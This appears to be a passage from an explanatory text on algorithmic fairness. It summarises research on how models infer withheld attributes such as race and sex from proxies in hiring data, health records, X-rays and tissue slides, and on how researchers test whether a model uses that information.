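A different problem arises when the remaining inputs only partly reveal the withheld variable. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants and an employer that had hired solely on work experience. Men had 11 years of experience on average and women had 5, so the employer hired men far more often. The data also recorded hair length, which tended to be longer for women but was irrelevant to past hiring. An ordinary model ignored hair length, reached 96% accuracy and hired women at 26% of the men's rate. A model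 trained to equalise hiring rates raised this to 105% by favouring long hair, but its accuracy fell to 74%. It rejected some short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough.

Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern in admissions records for about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers simulated past bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The other inputs, such as country and field of interest, predicted gender only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59. Training the model to equalise admission rates still used these inputs, and it turned 43 admissions in the test data into rejections, including those of 5 women whose records resembled men's.

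They also prove that a model which knows the group can do at least as well as a blind one. Among all rules that produce a given pair of approval rates, the most accurate one sets a separate cut-off for each group and approves the highest-scoring people within it. A blind model has to infer each person's group, and its errors distort the ranking within each group. On four of five public datasets, separate cut-offs brought the two groups' positive rates to within 1% of each other while matching the blind method's accuracy. The blind method did not bring them that close on any of the five. These experiments test only one blind method, and the proof assumes that the true probabilities are known. The larger obstacle is that separate cut-offs treat people differently by group, which blind methods were meant to avoid.

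Balancing decisions across guessed groups does not solve the problem either. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model's output can be independent of the most likely group given the inputs and still depend on the true group. Suppose a city has four equally large districts, in which group A makes up 95%, 60%, 40% and 5% of the residents, and everyone else is in group B. The most likely group is A in the first two districts and B in the other two. A lender that approves everyone in the first and third districts, and nobody else, approves half of each guessed group, but it approves 67.5% of the people who are actually in group A and 32.5% of those in group B.

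### When withholding the attribute narrows the gap

Höltgen and Oliver give evidence that simply leaving the attribute out, with no attempt to equalise outcomes, can still do some good. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they received a protected attribute, using three datasets:

| Task | Records | Attributes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000, US census | up to 1.66 million | sex, race |
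| Employment, US census | up to 3.24 million | sex, race |
| Employment for at least 6 of the next 24 months, Swiss job seekers | 69,372 | gender, citizenship |

For each task, they used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The cut-off was 0.5.

Withholding the attribute never reduced accuracy by as much as 1%, and sometimes increased it. The gap in positive decisions fell by 15% to 80%. For race in the census data, the reduction was around 20%. The largest reductions, about 80%, came from withholding sex from logistic regression on the income data and from boosted trees on the employment data.

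Part of the explanation is how logistic regression uses a group column. It adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of everyone in a group, which changes a probability near 0.5 much more than one near 0 or 1. Höltgen and Oliver calculate that an adjustment that raises a score from 0.90 to 0.95 would raise a score of 0.50 to 0.68. The adjustment therefore has its largest effect at the cut-off, where it changes decisions. Accuracy barely falls because people near the cut-off are almost as likely to have one outcome as the other, so reversing their decisions corrects about as many errors as it introduces.

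A smaller experiment on New York census records shows the effect. With education and sex as inputs, logistic regression predicted a high income for 47.7% of men and 21.2% of women. With education alone, the figures were 38.9% and 44.9%, because more of the women had advanced degrees. The gap shrank from 26.5 points to 6 and changed direction, while accuracy fell only from 70.0% to 69.9%.

These results are compatible with the averaging formula. Education predicts sex poorly, so it could restore little of the deleted column's influence. The full income models kept occupation and weekly working hours, which can predict sex better, but evidently not well enough to restore the original gap.

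Höltgen and Oliver also tested a cut-off of 0.25, as well as 0.5, using the Swiss data to approximate an Austrian system for profiling job seekers. That system, which was never put into use, would have denied training to people with less than a 25% chance of finding work. Boosted trees with access to gender placed 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men below the cut-off. Without gender, the figures were 6.1% and 4.5%, and the AUC for predicting employment fell only from 0.700 to 0.697.

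All of this evidence comes from tables with at most 29 inputs, which gave the blind models far fewer clues to combine than a browsing history would. Höltgen and Oliver did not compare their blind models with other remedies, such as the separate cut-offs that Lipton and colleagues favour. They do not claim that blindness is enough for fairness, and they note that including a protected attribute may do more good than harm in some medical settings. They advise training models both with and without the attribute where possible, which would also have revealed the harm in Reid and O'Callaghan's hiring example.

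## How much real data reveal about a withheld variable

How much the remaining inputs reveal about Z depends on the data. Models trained to predict race from other data range from almost no better than guessing to nearly perfect, and both extremes come from medicine.

Most of these studies report AUC, the ranking measure described earlier, on which guessing scores 0.5. Here it usually compares one group with everyone else, and it does not depend on a cut-off or on the size of each group. As a rough guide, if two groups are equally large and the model's scores follow bell curves of the same width in each, an AUC of 0.55 means the best cut-off sorts 54% of people correctly. An AUC of 0.66 corresponds to 61%, 0.81 to 73% and 0.98 to 93%. A high AUC on new cases shows that the information is present, but a low one may mean only that the model failed to extract it.

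### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image-recognition models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans alone. Radiologists widely believe this is almost impossible for a person. The chest X-ray models distinguished Asian, Black and White patients, and the others distinguished only Black and White patients.

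| Scan | Datasets | Patients | AUC, same dataset | AUC, different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 3 | 208,991 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 3 | 1,326 | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Mammogram | 1 | 27,160 | 0.81 | – |
| Neck X-ray | 1 | 997 | 0.91 | – |
| Hand X-ray | 1 | 691 | 0.87 or 0.91 (the article gives both) | – |

The results on different datasets matter because a model that had learned a quirk of one hospital, such as a marker in the corner of its films, should do badly elsewhere. Jabbour and colleagues obtained a lower score, 0.66, from the chest X-rays of 1,296 patients. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the score was lower because Jabbour's team retrained only the last layers of a model built on other data.

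Differences in body size and disease between racial groups do not seem to explain how well the models recognised race. A predictor given only body-mass index scored 0.55, and predictors given a list of diagnoses instead of the image scored between 0.52 and 0.61. Breast density and age together reached 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the mammograms themselves, and age, sex, disease and body size together reached only 0.65. Among patients whose chest X-rays showed no disease, the image models still scored between 0.91 and 0.95. Dimming the brightest parts of the X-rays, to hide differences in bone density, left scores of about 0.95 for Black patients.

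A model trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored 0.75, which fits this pattern less well. The article's main text does not discuss this figure, and matching the diseases may also have left fewer training images, so it is hard to know how much of the drop to attribute to disease. Disease could also contribute more than the score of 0.61 from the diagnoses suggests, because fourteen yes-or-no labels hold much less detail about a chest than an X-ray does.

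### Looking for the part that carries the signal

If one part of the image carried the information, a hospital could remove that part. Gichoya and colleagues therefore altered the chest X-rays in many ways and measured how much of the information remained. In the table below, the figures for noise, blur and masking come from their article. The others come from *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study.

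| Image given to the model | AUC for race | Trained on such images? |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.93–0.94 | yes |
| Reduced to 32 × 32 pixels | 0.78–0.79 | yes |
| Reduced to 4 × 4 pixels | 0.63–0.66 | yes |
| Random noise added | 0.74–0.80 | no |
| Blurred | 0.64–0.72 | no |
| Most influential regions masked | 0.67 or more | no |
| Lungs only | 0.68–0.74 | no |
| Everything except the lungs | 0.85–0.87 | no |
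| One ninth blacked out | 0.90–0.91 | yes |
| Only one ninth kept | 0.60–0.88 | yes |

Where the last column is "no", the model was trained only on clear, complete images and tested on altered ones. Part of the drop in score may come from the altered images being unfamiliar, so these scores probably understate how much information remained.

Filtering can separate an image into coarse variation, such as the outline of the chest, and fine variation, such as texture. Models trained on the coarse part alone did well until the filter visibly blurred the images. Models trained on the fine part alone still did well when the images contained no recognisable anatomy and the radiologists on the team could not tell that they were X-rays.

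The two tests on ninths of the image show why deleting part of it doesn't remove the signal. Blacking out any one square barely changed the score, and each square in the top row was nearly sufficient by itself, scoring 0.87 or 0.88. The signal was weaker in some places, and the middle square of the bottom row scored only 0.60. But a hospital that deleted one of the top squares would still leave much the same information in the others.

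Banerjee and colleagues could suppress the signal only by degrading the images severely, often well past the point where a radiologist could use them for diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that making models "colorblind" by removing racial features could be impossible in medical imaging. They recommended checking for racial disparities and designing models to equalise outcomes instead. Their experiments did not test whether a diagnostic model uses the racial information it contains.

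### Confounders and machine settings

Researchers still do not know what the X-ray models detected. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) suggest an explanation in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, based on ultrasound videos of the heart. They argue that a model can appear to recognise race when it is actually recognising *confounders*, other traits that are more common in one racial group than another.

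A model trained on 99,909 videos of the heart from Stanford predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93 in other Stanford patients and 0.85 in patients at Cedars-Sinai, a separate health system. For race, its AUCs were 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai. A model trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart had lower AUCs for race, from 0.54 to 0.60.

Duffy and colleagues then deliberately varied the mix of patients. In one training set, for example, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the other patients were women. As they increased the imbalance in sex or age from none to complete, the AUC for race rose from 0.53 to 0.85, about what the model achieved for sex and age. But an imbalance in race hardly changed how well the models predicted sex (0.81 to 0.83) or age group (0.80 to 0.84). Illnesses are another possible confounder, and a list of them predicted race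 with an AUC of 0.62 without any video. At Cedars-Sinai, chronic kidney disease was present in 41% of cases among Black patients and 25% among White patients.

This explanation does not easily apply to X-rays, where recorded age, sex, disease and body size together scored only 0.65. The lower resolution of the videos is also unlikely to explain the difference, because the videos were 112 × 112 pixels and chest X-rays reduced to 80 × 80 pixels still scored 0.90 to 0.92.

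For a designer who wants to withhold race, a confounder such as kidney disease is another proxy, because a model can use it to infer race. The source of the signal still matters, because a proxy that depends on one hospital's mix of patients may weaken at another. The source also affects how people interpret the finding. Duffy and colleagues worry that unexplained predictions of race will encourage the false belief that race reflects distinct biological features.

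Models might also predict race from the settings of the imaging machine. Gichoya and colleagues found that models trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital site still predicted race. They also noted that two of their chest X-ray datasets came from hospitals that imaged all patients in the same locations by the same processes. But one machine can take images at different settings. Lotter (2024) reported in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* that these settings affect the prediction of race. He also found that correcting for them reduces underdiagnosis bias, in which a model wrongly declares patients healthy more often in some groups than in others.

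Lotter's result suggests that part of the signal comes from how hospitals take the images, though this may not fully explain it. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) examines how the preparation of chest X-rays affects the racial information in them. It cites *Drop the shortcuts* (2024), which reported that image augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images, makes race harder to detect.

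### Health records beyond name and address

In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) tested the common belief that race keeps getting easier to infer as a dataset grows. They had the health records of 7.7 million patients at American primary-care practices and analysed the 5,178,620 whose records included a surname and a single self-reported race or ethnicity.

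Names and addresses already reveal a good deal. The standard method for inferring race from them multiplies three probabilities and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 across all groups:

P(R | S, F, G) ∝ P(R | S) × P(F | R) × P(G | R),

where R is race, S is the surname, F is the first name and G is a small census area. The formula assumes that, within each racial group, surname, first name and area are independent. Take a patient called Michael Smith. From the surname alone, he has a 71% chance of being White and a 23% chance of being Black. With the first name and one particular census area from Cheng and colleagues' example, the probabilities become about 87% for White, 11% for American Indian or Alaska Native, and 0.4% for Black.

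A *random forest*, which combines many decision trees, did slightly better than the formula with the same information. It assigned 88.1% of patients to the right one of five groups, compared with 86.4% for the formula. Labeling every patient White would have been right for 75.5%.

Cheng and colleagues then added the rest of the record in stages and used six racial groups instead of five. The additions included age, marital status, smoking, insurance, visits, allergies, blood pressure, procedures and 1,000 diagnosis codes, and brought the total to 1,232 features.

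| Measure | Name and address | All 1,232 features |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, average over groups | 0.893 | 0.907 |
| AUPRC, average over groups | 0.585 | 0.621 |
| AUPRC, all patients pooled | 0.933 | 0.944 |
| Black patients whom the model labels Black | 40.1% | 44.2% |
| Patients labelled Black who are Black | 74.2% | 78.8% |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures what share of the people the model assigns to a group belong to it, averaged as the threshold is lowered to find more of the group's members. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the group's share of the population, so AUPRC shows poor results on small groups that can be missed with AUC. Even with the whole record, the model missed more than half of the Black patients.

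The small gain does not mean that medical records say little about race. Let N stand for name and address and M for the rest of the record. Mutual information then divides into two parts:

I(Z; N, M) = I(Z; N) + I(Z; M | N).

Cheng and colleagues' comparison concerns the last term, which is the information the record adds for someone who already has the name and address. That term can be small even when M is informative by itself. For example, if the lender's table had a second column that copied the postcode, that column alone would carry 0.53 bits about the group, but it would add nothing for someone who already had the postcode.

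Other results show that M does carry information. Kim and colleagues, cited by Cheng and colleagues, reached an AUC of 0.833 using the demographic details and diagnoses of over 1.5 million anonymised patients in Chicago and New York. In Cheng and colleagues' own tests, accuracy without names and addresses approached, but never reached, the accuracy that names and addresses gave.

The small gain is more surprising because the selection of diagnosis codes favoured those statistically associated with race. But the records were incomplete, with immunisations listed for fewer than 10% of patients, and clinical notes may contain more information about race. The result is still evidence against the idea that every new column adds new information. Age, insurance, illness and place of residence overlap far more than the independent features in the earlier calculation.

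According to Cheng and colleagues, Gillis (2021) found that the usual inputs for pricing credit predicted race better than postcodes did in Boston mortgage data. Lenders often treat the postcode as the proxy to remove, but a lender that deleted it would keep the stronger proxy. If the other inputs predicted race only weakly, a regulator with no record of race would find it harder to infer race and measure disparities.

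### Tissue slides, organ by organ

Redundancy also varies within a single type of image. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied 1.3 million microscope slides of stained tissue from 257,322 patients of Mount Sinai, a New York health system. They ran the slides through an existing pathology model without retraining it. For each of 25 organs, they then trained predictors of sex, age group and race on the model's representations, leaving out the breast and reproductive organs when predicting sex.

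| Attribute | Average AUC | Lowest organ | Highest organ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.828 | pancreas, 0.594 | stomach, 0.970 |
| Age group | 0.733 | pancreas, 0.545 | breast, 0.882 |
| Self-reported race | 0.662 | pancreas, 0.526 | skin, 0.793 |

The averages for race are not directly comparable with those for X-rays because Chen and colleagues used five categories, including Hispanic or Latino and a mixed category called Other. Predictions for Other were close to chance.

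Differences in diagnosis explained little of the signal. When the researchers tested the predictors only among patients with similar diagnoses, the average AUC fell by about 0.01 for sex and race and 0.02 for age. They also trained new predictors on small groups of patients, balanced by race and matched by diagnosis, which reduced the average AUC for race to 0.594. Most of that drop came from the new training method, since the same method without matching gave an average of 0.607. For skin, the AUC for race was still 0.728 with matching.

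Chen and colleagues list pigment in the epidermis, the outer layer of the skin, as a possible source of the signal. Their earlier work on skin slides also pointed to the epidermis, so this signal may be easier to locate than the one in X-rays. But doctors may also take biopsies from different parts of the body, or for different complaints, in different racial groups. Laboratories also leave traces on their slides, and models can identify which institution supplied a slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, even after standard colour correction. Mount Sinai stained and scanned its slides centrally, which should reduce this problem, but no one has yet repeated the results elsewhere.

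### What seems to make a domain redundant

These studies used different patients, racial categories and models, so any general explanation must be inferred from uneven evidence. The number of inputs does not seem to determine how well a model predicts race. Sixteen pixels of a chest X-ray predicted race better than body-mass index did, while adding more than a thousand coded facts to names and addresses raised the average AUC by only 0.014.

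A more likely factor is how directly Z, or something closely tied to it, affects the recorded data. Families pass on surnames, and segregation shapes where people live. Sex affects the structure of the heart, which would explain why ultrasound reveals sex much better than race. Combining such clues helps only if each adds information the others lack, which may be why the rest of the health record contributed so little.

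Raw recordings also seem more likely to reveal a withheld variable than fields that people chose to record. An X-ray keeps whatever reaches the detector, including patterns that nobody has named, while a diagnosis code keeps only what a doctor thought worth recording. The chest X-ray study comes closest to a direct comparison, because its images and disease labels came from the same datasets. Race predictions scored 0.98 from the images and at most 0.61 from the labels. But slides of the pancreas, which are also raw images, revealed almost nothing about race.

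If this account is right, a designer has to measure redundancy on the inputs and population in question, because the type of data alone is not enough to judge it. At Mount Sinai, the same method applied to the same kind of slide gave 0.79 for skin and 0.53 for the pancreas, so a single figure for "tissue slides" would have been misleading about both.

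## Containing information and using it

A model's internal representation can contain information about the withheld variable Z without that information affecting the output. A representation *contains* information about Z if it is statistically dependent on Z. The model *uses* the information if changing it, while leaving the rest of the representation alone, would change the output. A probe tests only whether the representation contains the information.

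Suppose the lender adds each applicant's repayment record to the postcode and trains a small network. Let r be a repayment score, and let p be 1 for North and −1 for South. The network's last representation has two entries,

a = r + p and b = r − p,

and its output layer adds them to get the final score, a + b = 2r. The postcode cancels out, so changing p has no effect on the score. A probe can instead subtract the entries to get a − b = 2p, which reveals the postcode exactly and so the group for 90% of applicants. Both entries depend on the postcode and the output layer gives weight to both, so checking which entries it reads would wrongly suggest that it uses the postcode. The scores could still differ between the groups if their repayment records did.

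*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) distinguishes two ways a representation can contain information about a variable. The representation *encodes* the variable if their mutual information exceeds some threshold, and the variable is *decodable* if a predictor from a stated class can recover it accurately enough. A variable can be encoded without being decodable. For example, a representation that keeps the size of a number but loses its sign has information about the number, yet no predictor can recover the number accurately. A decodable variable may also go unused, because setting it to different values may leave the classifier's output unchanged.

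Whether a model uses Z also depends on what counts as its output. The scores of the lender's earlier blind model revealed the postcode, but with a low enough cut-off it approved everyone and its decisions revealed nothing. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) states the general rule. If a model computes scores S from a representation R, and a decision D from S, then

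H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | D).

Each step can lose information about Z but cannot add any. A decision that reveals nothing about Z therefore does not limit how much information about Z an earlier layer can contain.

### Retraining the last layer

Gichoya and colleagues, whose X-ray models recognised race with high accuracy, also predicted race from the representations of a model trained to detect disease. They concluded that such models risk relying on race in their diagnoses. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examines whether this kind of test can show that a model uses race.

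The test freezes all but the last layer of the disease model, replaces that last layer with a new one, and trains the new layer to predict race. Glocker and colleagues use coloured shapes plotted on two features to explain what a good score could mean. The task is to tell blue from orange, and the question is whether the model uses shape to do so.

- The tasks may need different features. If colour depends only on the first feature and shape only on the second, a representation built for colour is useless for shape.
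- They may need the same features in different combinations, like a + b and a − b in the lender's network. Shape is then perfectly recoverable but irrelevant to colour.
- Their answers may be correlated. If most blue items are crosses, solving one task largely solves the other, and a colour model may be using shape.

A low score suggests that disease and race prediction rely on different features, because the new layer could always copy the old layer's weights and then predict race at least as well as the disease score does. A high score could result from either shared features or correlated answers, so Glocker and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for showing that the model uses race information.

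They confirmed the problem on two public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which together contain about 310,000 scans. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing each racial group from the other two on CheXpert.

| What the frozen layers had learned from | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Chest X-rays of White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
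| ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random settings) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The photograph model had not been trained on X-rays, so it could not have learned to detect race in them, but it scored as well as the disease model. Even random layers preserved some of the signal.

In the first of three other checks, Glocker and colleagues resampled the test set so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and similar rates of disease. On the original CheXpert test set, the model wrongly classified 23% of ill Black patients as having no finding, against 20% of ill White patients. On the resampled set the rate was 20% for both, which suggests that the gap came from the mix of patients. A different gap remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The model detected 72% of cases in Black patients, 78% in White patients and 80%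 in Asian patients.

The second check was multitask learning. They trained one model to predict disease, race and sex together, reasoning that race labels should improve disease detection if the tasks were closely related. Detection stayed about the same. The labels would also not help a disease model that already recognised race, but such a model should predict race about as well as the multitask model once its last layer was retrained for that task. The retrained disease model's average AUC was about 0.17 lower than the multitask model's for race and 0.07 lower for sex.

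The third check was to find the directions in which the representations varied most. In the multitask model, patients differed by sex mainly along the first direction, by disease along the second, and by race along the third and fourth. This resembles a case in which the tasks share features but their answers are unrelated. In the ordinary disease model, plots showed no obvious pattern for race or sex, although younger patients clustered with the healthy ones.

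These checks gave no strong evidence that the disease models used race, but they could not rule out a weak effect. In statistical tests, pleural effusion scores were distributed differently for Black patients even on the resampled set.

### Stronger encoding and larger gaps

If models do use demographic information, those that contain more of it might treat groups less equally. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested this with 3,456 models trained on MIMIC-CXR. The models differed in the condition to detect, the protected attribute, the training method and its settings. The researchers measured how well a new last layer on each model predicted the attribute, and how much more often the model missed disease in one group than in another.

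Among models that detected healthy X-rays, the correlation between the two measures was 0.82 for age and 0.81 for sex and race combined. It was 0.71 for race among models that detected effusion and 0.59 for sex among models that detected a collapsed lung. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may encode an attribute without using it, and some training setting could increase both measures and so produce a correlation across models.

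Changing the training method gives more direct evidence. The rate at which ordinary models missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Some methods closed this gap with little loss of overall performance. One of them trains the model so that an opposing classifier cannot recover the age group from its representation. That this closed the gap suggests the ordinary models were using age. Another method closed the gap by giving more weight to the worst-served group, without trying to remove any information.

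Models with equal error rates across patient groups at one hospital often had unequal rates at others. Yang and colleagues tested the models on X-rays from five other collections and compared the gaps in error rates between groups with those on MIMIC-CXR. For effusion, with patients grouped by age, the correlation was 0.98, so the fairest models remained the fairest. For collapsed lung, with patients grouped by both sex and race, it was −0.50. Five of the 16 combinations of condition and attribute had a negative correlation, and three more had a weak positive one.

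A developer may have data from only one hospital when choosing a model. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model whose representation revealed least about the attribute led, on average over 42 comparisons, to smaller gaps between groups at other hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the first hospital. One possible reason is that a model can equalise its errors at the first hospital by adjusting for each group, and those adjustments may not suit another hospital's patients.

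### Equal outcomes that depend on the group

*Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) reports adjustments of this kind in networks trained to give two groups equal rates of positive decisions. The researchers used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling", "young", "male" and "attractive". They made 72 pairs from nine labels, each with one label to predict and another to treat as the protected attribute.

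The networks never received the protected attribute as an input. During training, a penalty on the squared difference between the groups' average scores pushed the networks towards equal outcomes. For each pair, Lohaus and colleagues trained networks at 12 penalty strengths, then trained a probe to predict the protected attribute from the last layer.

A stronger penalty made the protected attribute easier to recover in 71 of the 72 pairs, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to predict "attractive" and the protected attribute was "male", the probe's accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

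Lipton and colleagues' result about separate cut-offs implies that a network has to treat the groups' scores differently to equalise outcomes with the least loss of accuracy. Training it with a penalty for unequal outcomes therefore encourages it to identify the group.

To see whether the networks really worked this way, Lohaus and colleagues built one that did so openly. It had two outputs, a score f(x) for the task and an estimate g(x) of the group, which they combined as

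F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂.

With suitable values of a₁ and a₂, this formula reproduced the decisions of a network trained with the penalty about as closely as retraining that network from a different random start did. Conversely, subtracting a multiple of g(x) from the penalised network's score recovered the decisions of an ordinary network.

They used the formula to test whether decisions would change if a person appeared to belong to the other group. They replaced each person's g(x) with the median value for the other group and counted how many decisions changed. For the most equal networks predicting "attractive", up to 30% of decisions changed, compared with about 7% when they retrained a network from another random start. For "smiling", where the penalty had reduced the gap only from 15 to 10 percentage points, few decisions changed and the test was inconclusive. They made the swap in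 the reconstruction, so the results are evidence about the original network only to the extent that the two agree.

In these networks, equal outcomes did not mean that information about gender was absent. The last layer contained more of it as the decisions contained less. Lohaus and colleagues do not expect the same behaviour from methods that try to remove group information from the representation itself, although earlier layers might still contain it.

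They also argue that such networks may break American employment law, which forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex even when they are meant to correct a disadvantage. In an appendix on the law, they contend that it makes no difference whether a decision-maker is told a person's group or infers it from a photograph. Legal scholars disagree about this. Kroll and colleagues, whom the appendix discusses, considered it safer to design a system not to discriminate than to adjust its scores afterwards.

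### Interventions

A researcher can show that a model uses information only by changing it and seeing whether the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends this as the usual way to connect what a representation contains with what later computations do. An early version, amnesic probing, removes whatever a probe has found and measures the effect on the model's behaviour. Elazar and colleagues used it in 2021 to show that a probe's accuracy need not match the importance of the information to the task, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts.

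In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They took representations from six existing image models and studied 24 patient characteristics, including 20 illnesses. For each characteristic, they used linear regression to predict the representation from it and subtracted the prediction. They then trained a new classifier on the remainder and measured how much worse it detected each of ten conditions.

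| Characteristic | AUC for predicting it | Fall in AUC for detecting conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest of the 24 characteristics to predict, and removing it made almost no difference. Removing heart failure, which was harder to predict, had the largest effect. The strength of a characteristic's association with the condition in question explained about half of the variation in the effect.

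The training objective also affects whether a model uses the information it contains. *The Objective Decides* (2026) describes a model of a physical system that did not use a conserved quantity, even though the quantity could be decoded almost perfectly from its internal state. When the objective rewarded keeping that quantity constant, the direction that encoded it in the representation began to affect the predictions. The penalty for unequal outcomes had a similar effect on Lohaus and colleagues' networks.

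In Kim and colleagues' data, the classifiers also performed unequally across racial groups whether or not they could use race. Their detection AUC differed between groups by 0.069 on average, far more than the 0.0015 they lost without race, and removing race left the gap almost unchanged. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between groups in how conditions appear and how common they are.

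### Encoding and exposure

*Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) tested whether patients whose age, sex or race is easy to predict are also easier to identify as part of a model's training data. "Exposure" here means the privacy risk from a *membership inference attack*, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to guess whether it was trained on a particular patient's records.

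They sampled 15,000 patients each from CheXpert and NIH ChestX-ray14, and got representations of the images from three existing image models. In each configuration, they trained 200 small classifiers on random halves of 10,500 patients, so that each patient was in the training data of exactly 100. They measured how exposed a patient was by comparing the outputs of the classifiers trained with that patient's data and those trained without it. The other measure was the probability a linear probe gave to the patient's true age group, sex or race, corrected for how common each group was.

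The two measures were almost unrelated. On CheXpert, none of the 72 correlations exceeded 0.035 in absolute value, and all passed a test for showing that an association is negligible, which is a stronger result than failing to find an association. On the NIH data, 22 of 28 correlations passed the same test. The six exceptions all concerned age and were negative, so patients whose age was easier to predict were slightly less exposed.

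How the researchers trained the classifiers mattered much more. With representations from RAD-DINO, a model built for radiology, the attack had an AUC of 0.694 against a linear classifier and 0.907 against a small neural network trained for 30 passes through the data. The two classifiers detected disease about equally well. Stopping the neural network's training after five passes lowered the attack's AUC to 0.694.

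Askari and Golnari then removed the information about age, sex and race that a linear model could extract, and retrained the classifiers. The attack on the neural network was just as successful, with an AUC of 0.913, but the classifiers made different diagnoses. With BiomedCLIP, an image model trained on biomedical pictures and text, ill patients under 40 had been declared healthy at a rate 16.7 percentage points higher than those in the largest age group. This gap fell to 5.4 points, and with RAD-DINO it fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. For patients over 80, the BiomedCLIP rate went from 2.7 points below the largest group's to 3.5 points above it.

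This suggests that the original classifiers used youth as a sign of health. The estimates come from three training runs, and an apparent reduction in the gap between Black and White patients was too uncertain to count as a finding. Kim and colleagues found no such improvement when they removed age together with two heart conditions, but they compared groups by AUC. A group's AUC can stay the same even when a shift in its scores changes how often the classifier misses disease in that group.

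### Second copies and collateral damage

An intervention can leave some of the information behind. After Kim and colleagues' linear removal, a neural network could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. After Askari and Golnari's linear removal, a neural network could still predict sex from RAD-DINO with an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.998 before. A neural network might use this remaining information even though a linear classifier cannot. The membership attack's unchanged success therefore does not prove that demographic information is irrelevant to it.

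Retraining a model after erasing information can also hide the model's original use of that information. Suppose the lender's network uses the postcode and stores it in two places. If a researcher erases one copy and retrains the output layer, the new layer can use the other copy and give the same scores. The test would then wrongly suggest that the original network didn't use the postcode. Both X-ray studies retrained their classifiers after removal, so their results show how much the task benefits from the erased information, which may differ from how much the original classifier relied on it. Keeping the later layers fixed avoids this problem, but they may then receive representations unlike any they were trained on.

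The opposite error is to remove too much. When Kim and colleagues removed information about heart failure and another heart condition, the racial gap widened from 0.071 to 0.079. They think the removal also took away signs of disease, unevenly across groups. A fall in performance can therefore come from damage to other information. One safeguard is to remove random directions as well and compare the effects. Kim and colleagues did this for five characteristics, using a more thorough nonlinear removal, and the order of importance stayed the same, with sex and race ranked lowest.

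Where researchers intervene in a model also matters. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined how a language model represents its user's expertise. A probe recovered this information best at layer 8, but altering it there had no effect on the output. The same alteration had most of its expected effect past the model's midpoint, near layer 36, where probes found little. Intervening only at layer 8 would therefore have wrongly suggested that the model ignored the user's expertise. The experiment covered one model and 28 synthetic base conversations.

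## Proxy use inside a model

A model has *proxy use* of a withheld variable Z if the result of one of its intermediate computations is associated with Z and also influences the output. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues proposed this definition in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) as a way to enforce privacy rules. One of their examples is Target, an American retailer that used shopping histories to predict which customers were pregnant and advertised baby products to them. Nobody can stop a company with such data from being able to guess who is pregnant, so the researchers instead require its systems to "simulate ignorance" of the protected fact. Their companion paper, *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, applies the same definition to race and gender.

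### Splitting a program in two

The definition treats a model as a program p and splits it into two parts. The inner program, p₁, computes an intermediate result from the inputs. The outer program, p₂, computes the output from that result and the original inputs. Putting p₁ back into p₂ gives p. For the blind lender that approves everyone in North, p₁ could be the test "is the postcode North?" and p₂ the rule "approve if the answer is yes".

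The intermediate result is *influential* if, for some applicant, changing it while holding the other inputs fixed changes the output of p₂. This is interference again, applied to an intermediate result instead of an input. The program has proxy use of Z if it can be split so that the intermediate result is both influential and a proxy for Z.

In the basic version of the definition, only a perfect proxy counts. A variable X is a perfect proxy for Z if there are functions f and g such that

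Pr(Z = f(X)) = 1 and Pr(X = g(Z)) = 1.

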